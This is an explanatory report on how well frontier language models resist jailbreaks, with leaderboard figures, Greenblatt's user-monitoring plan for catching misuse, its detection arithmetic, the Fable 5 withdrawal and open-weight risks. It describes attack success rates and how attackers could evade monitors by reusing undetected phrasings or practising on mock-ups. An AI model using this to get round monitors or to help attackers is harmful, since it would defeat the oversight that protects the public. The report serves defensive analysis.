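By July 2026, companies differed greatly in how well their models resisted attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI ran the same attacks on the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. The researchers assembled 1,000 attacks at random from mostly public components, and an experienced attacker put together another 500. The test set had 360 harmful requests, spread evenly over five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one domain.

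| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks worked on Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost for cyberattacks at $24. Grok 4.5 was clearly safer than its predecessor, Grok 4.3, only in biology, where the number of the expert's attacks that were universal fell from ten to none. In the other four domains it did about as badly or worse.

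The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, and nobody broke either model at that price. If a universal jailbreak exists for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, finding it by random search with FAR.AI's toolkit would probably cost at least that much. The figure does not apply to an attacker with a better method. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies, which they note can be particularly effective against the best-defended models but would have cost too much to run at this scale.

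Judging the answers was also a problem, much as Rando and colleagues had warned. FAR.AI used three automated graders and checked them against human labels on 600 responses. The graders misclassified only 2.3 percent of failed attacks as successes, but 23.6 percent of successful attacks as failures. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. The same error could in principle hide a weakness in the other two models, but only if an attack came fairly close to the threshold.

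In June, Franco had used automated attacks to get 702 harmful answers from Fable 5 (*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). Franco counted every attempt separately, across ten broad categories that included insults, misinformation and copyright infringement, and the most successful type of attack worked in 6.1 percent of attempts. FAR.AI tested whether a single attack would get a model to answer most requests on a dangerous subject, so a model could fail hundreds of times on Franco's measure and not once on FAR.AI's. But nearly all of Franco's successes came from attacks that adapted or used persuasion, while attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way worked on Fable 5 in 0.04 percent of attempts. FAR.AI's tests may have found no failures in Fable 5 partly because they left out some attacks.

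The contrast between the companies is still the most important result since 2023. Attacks that succeeded on two flagship models for under $300 failed completely on two others, and Timm and colleagues say that the defences the first two lack are publicly described and already in commercial use. By contrast, even the leading groups working on image classifiers gained only a few points in several years, although they could use all the published methods. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has worked on robustness for a decade, seems to have become more hopeful. Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview about the leaderboard, introduces him as having been "until recently fairly bearish" about defences against malicious users.

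### Models released since September 2026

Newer models still resist most jailbreak attempts, but not all. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds, using attacks that the company collects partly through public contests. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, the chance was 1.4 percent on chemical weapons and 2.9 percent on biological ones. For GPT-6.2 Sol, it was 2.3 and 3.3 percent. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released a day later, was more vulnerable, at 5.7 and 6.2 percent.

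These rates are far below the 40-odd percent measured for GPT-4 in 2023, though the requests and attacks differ. They are still high for an attacker who can keep trying. A rate of 2.9 percent means about one success in every 34 attempts, although a single success is much less useful than a universal jailbreak.

Gray Swan also ran a contest from 16 to 27 November in which 4,508 people sent about 5.7 million messages to some two dozen models. They succeeded 2.8 percent of the time, with rates from 0.3 percent on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at all. O'Gara had argued that a partial defence is worth having because most people cannot devise an attack. The contest is fairly direct evidence that most people cannot, since those who enter such contests are presumably better at it than most.

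Two other sets of tests of the new OpenAI models measure something other than resistance to jailbreaks. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers what the models can do with their cyber safeguards switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a benchmark of requests, made without any jailbreak, for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The model refused every request with OpenAI's classifiers running, but an early variant tested without them refused only 2.1 percent. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request without the classifiers.

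OpenAI corrected this fault before release, and the updated variant refused everything even without the classifiers. Without the fix, ordinary users would not have noticed the fault, because the classifiers would have blocked the same requests. But anyone who bypassed the classifiers would have had access to a model that hardly ever refused.

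## Can a provider prevent misuse if its model can be tricked?

Skilled people can still get dangerous answers out of well-defended models some of the time. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in 2023 that a provider can tolerate this. In a comment on O'Gara's post, he agreed with almost all of it but thought it underrated the other safeguards a company can use when it runs a model on its own servers. He later expanded the comment into a Redwood Research post, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. He thought GPT-4 and Claude 2 were probably robust enough already, as long as the company monitored its users closely and banned those it caught misusing the model.

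### Greenblatt's safeguards

Greenblatt imagines a small group with no top experts that wants to build a bioweapon and keeps getting stuck. The model gives the group many hours of advice that human experts would refuse to give. He guesses that this would take at least hundreds of queries, possibly thousands, and each is a chance for the provider to notice.

The provider would first remove virology and synthetic biology from the training data and check that the resulting model contains little information about either. Most customers would use that model. Biologists who need the excluded material would use a separate model, trained further on it, at perhaps five times the price. They would have to prove their identity, for instance with a passport, which would make it hard to open a new account after a ban and would make prosecution possible.

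Several monitors would then check the traffic on the biology service. Greenblatt wanted them to differ, so that a trick that fooled one would be unlikely to fool them all. For example, one might read only the model's answers and another a paraphrase of the conversation. Specialists would read the most suspicious queries, perhaps 1 percent of them. If they found evidence of bioterrorism, the company would permanently ban the user and tell the FBI. It would also permanently ban anyone who attempted a jailbreak. The company would not tell users that a monitor had flagged them, because people who learn which attempts fail can adjust the next one.

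Greenblatt treats cybercrime differently because thousands of people already hack for a living. A model that is not far better than they are does harm mainly by making their work cheaper, so it has to be used heavily to do much damage. He suggested that keeping damage below $100 million might only require keeping harmful queries below 100,000, which works out to $1,000 of damage per query. A provider could miss many such queries without a catastrophe.

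The company would also have fewer ways to catch hackers. Its main model has to be good at programming, so the company can't confine hacking skills to a separate service, and checking every customer's identity may be impractical. Greenblatt proposed running cheap monitors on all traffic and more expensive ones on a sample, with people reviewing perhaps 0.01 percent. The company would keep a running estimate of the damage and start checking identities if that estimate rose too high.

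The reasoning about cybercrime has held up less well than the reasoning about biology. It depended on models not being massively better than human hackers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's Mythos 5 model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Models can also now work for hours on a single instruction, so $1,000 per query may be far too low.

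### How reliable the monitors must be

Greenblatt's main example concerns the biology service. Suppose the company can afford to have people read one query in every thousand. Since nearly all queries are harmless, this amounts to a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, meaning that the monitors flag one harmless query in a thousand. Suppose also that, at this setting, they flag only 5 percent of the harmful queries from a competent attacker. If the attacker needs $n$ queries and the monitors flag each with probability $q$, the chance of catching the attacker in time is

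$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.05$ and $n = 100$, this gives $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4 percent. Monitors that miss 19 out of 20 harmful queries would still catch almost everyone who sends 100 of them, because one detection is enough for a ban.

The result is sensitive to both numbers.

| Detection rate per query | Queries the attacker needs | Chance of catching the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 99.4% |
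| 5% | 30 | 79% |
| 5% | 10 | 40% |
| 1% | 100 | 63% |
| 1% | 10 | 10% |

Greenblatt acknowledged in a footnote that a model might help a great deal through a few brilliant answers, in which case 1 to 30 queries could be dangerous. He doubted that such answers would help much with bioterrorism, but said the disagreement might depend on this point.

The number of attackers matters as well. If 200 people try independently, each with a 0.6 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70 percent. Greenblatt answered that if the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to make bioweapons with the company's models, the company would either close the biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable. The company would expect to catch about 199 of the 200, so it would have plenty of warning unless they all acted at once.

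A harder problem is that the formula is valid only if detections are independent across queries, and with a jailbreak they aren't. If a phrasing gets past the monitors once, it will probably get past them again, and sending a hundred queries is then hardly riskier for the attacker than sending one.

Suppose half of all attackers have a method that the monitors never detect, and the other half face a 10 percent risk on each query. The average detection rate is still 5 percent, but the chance of catching an attacker who needs 100 queries falls from 99.4 percent to 50 percent. In general, when the rate $q$ varies between attackers, the chance becomes

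$$P = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[(1-q)^n\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over attackers. The curve $(1-q)^n$ bends upwards, so for the same average rate this is never higher than the simple formula gives, and for large $n$ it can be much lower. In the extreme case, where the monitors always detect some methods and never detect the rest, the chance is 5 percent however many queries the attacker sends.

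Greenblatt's safeguards are largely meant to prevent this. Varied monitors make it less likely that one method beats them all, and a ban after the first detection stops the attacker from finding such a method by trial and error. But attackers could practise elsewhere, such as on a mock-up of the system built from open-weight models. Greenblatt therefore wanted experts in biology and language models to attack the system with the same freedom, to show that even they couldn't get through about 50 varied queries without very probably being detected. This is a much better test than measuring the average detection rate, because it would expose a method that works every time.

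### The cost of human review

O'Gara liked the plan but pointed out that it still relied on automated monitors. If those were easy to fool, people would have to read more of the traffic, and he estimated what it would cost to read all of it. A ChatGPT Plus subscriber who sends 10 queries a day sends 300 a month. A reviewer who spends 15 seconds on each needs 75 minutes to read them. At wages of $5 to $15 an hour, that costs $6.25 to $18.75 per user per month, out of a $20 subscription. Reading every Google search at a cent each would cost about $30 billion a year, or two thirds of what he estimated Google earned from search.

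Monitors that could safely discard 99 percent of queries would cut these costs by 99 percent. O'Gara doubted that monitors could do this, because attacks on detection systems often succeeded 50 or even 100 percent of the time. Greenblatt replied that the attackers in those studies had presumably been able to keep trying, which his plan would prevent. His example also allows for attacks that fool the monitors 95 percent of the time, since it assumes a detection rate of only 5 percent.

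O'Gara then restated the requirement as "5% precision" and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. The 5 percent is a detection rate, the share of harmful queries that the monitors flag, not precision, which is the share of flagged queries that are harmful. If biologists send a million harmless queries and one attacker sends 100 harmful ones, reviewers will see about 1,000 false alarms and 5 harmful queries, a precision of half a percent. O'Gara also suggested a research exercise with 100 malicious queries among a trillion. At the same rates, reviewers would have to find 5 malicious queries among a billion false alarms. A separate biology service therefore helps the defender a lot, because it keeps most of the harmless traffic away from the reviewers.

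By the end of their exchange, O'Gara and Greenblatt mostly agreed. O'Gara thought Claude 2 would probably meet Greenblatt's requirement, and that simple monitoring might be fairly cheap and effective. Greenblatt agreed that making the model and its monitors more robust would help considerably. O'Gara still worried about models that accept images, where attacks might evade monitors more than 95 percent of the time. Greenblatt answered that some monitors could read only the model's written answers.

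O'Gara rightly added that nobody had publicly built or tested any of these defences, which limits what we can conclude from hypothetical numbers, including the 5 percent.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Companies have since put parts of such a plan into practice. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems. The separate release for partners resembles the separate service Greenblatt proposed for biologists, but it applies to cybersecurity, where he had thought such a service impossible. Anthropic also began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

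Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals. According to Lawfare, the United States had applied export controls to the chips used to train AI models, but never to a model itself. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everybody. Greenblatt had proposed passport checks for a different purpose, and they would have shown Anthropic its users' nationality.

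The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called this a narrow jailbreak and no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company wrote that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any provider, and that applying the same standard to every company would halt new releases. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could write the same demonstration.

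Government officials gave a different account. A senior official blamed Anthropic's response to concerns about the vulnerabilities, according to Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Another told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders sided with Anthropic on the technical question in an open letter. Both views could be right, because the flaw may have been minor and Anthropic may still have handled it badly.

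The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company had already set its classifiers to block many probably innocent requests, so that a minor jailbreak would unlock only those and not dangerous ones.

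When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and tells the user. Greenblatt had listed passing suspicious queries to a weaker model as an option, but warned that it lets people learn from their failures. Anthropic's approach is better for the many customers blocked by mistake, but it gives up some of the secrecy that his calculation depends on.

The episode is a poor test of Greenblatt's plan, because Amazon showed that people could trick the model, which he took for granted. His argument depends on whether Anthropic would have caught and banned a criminal who used the technique for weeks, which the episode doesn't show. The tests of Anthropic's classifiers don't show this either, because participants sent hundreds of thousands of queries, far more than a user could send if every detection led to a ban.

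The withdrawal did show that a provider may need more robustness than Greenblatt's arithmetic implies. Under his plan, a company accepts that some jailbreaks will work and relies on catching the people who use them. He had expected restricting powerful models to become politically feasible for governments once society noticed large-scale damage. The Commerce Department acted within three days of release without waiting for misuse, and no specific threat was made public.

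The government has been closely involved in releases since then. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the two models and to notify the government of malicious activity. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Lawfare, October 2026) points out that the administration had still not released the text, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. A company therefore can't tell in advance how serious a jailbreak has to be before it loses the right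 to sell a model.

Anthropic is drafting a common scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would grade a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it needs and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure.

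### Anthropic's release pause

In November Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and on how they test them. In a passage quoted by Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, he disclosed the pause and said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

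The same essay announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explains that the delay was mainly meant to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve alignment. The release pause, unlike the training delay, concerns misuse by customers.

The pause supports O'Gara's argument more than Greenblatt's. Anthropic already had monitoring, data retention and some of the most jailbreak-resistant models on the market, and it still judged its classifiers inadequate for the next model. A classifier that is good enough for one model may be too weak for a more capable one, because each query that gets through can do more harm. Greenblatt's formula implies the same, since a more capable model may need fewer queries to cause a catastrophe. But holding back a model is also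 a way to prevent misuse without making the model robust, though it is expensive.

### Open-weight models

None of these safeguards apply to a model that people run on their own computers. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its parameters. O'Gara's argument assumed that closed models would be the more dangerous ones. Greenblatt acknowledged in the Redwood Research post that his measures do nothing about open models, and he thought developers should not publish the parameters of a model that makes bioweapons much easier to build until the world has strong enough defences.

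Even if closed models are more dangerous, safeguards on them help only until open-weight models catch up. If open models were six months behind in hacking, for example, anyone could download the skills that a company guards in a new model six months after its release. Software companies could use those months to fix vulnerabilities, but biological defences take much longer to build. The June withdrawal may also have pushed some customers towards open models. The Chinese company Z.ai released one the next day, and Lawfare notes that it advertised access without borders.

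Removing dangerous material from the training data is one of the few safeguards that remain in a model after its developer publishes it. O'Gara wanted this to be standard practice, and Greenblatt's plan for biology begins with it.

O'Gara also saw limits to removing dangerous knowledge from a model. The model may work out that knowledge from harmless sources such as computer science textbooks, which a company can't remove if it wants the model to program well. Removal may be more promising in biology, because a model can write software without knowing any virology. But anyone with the model's parameters, the removed material and enough computing power can train the knowledge back in.
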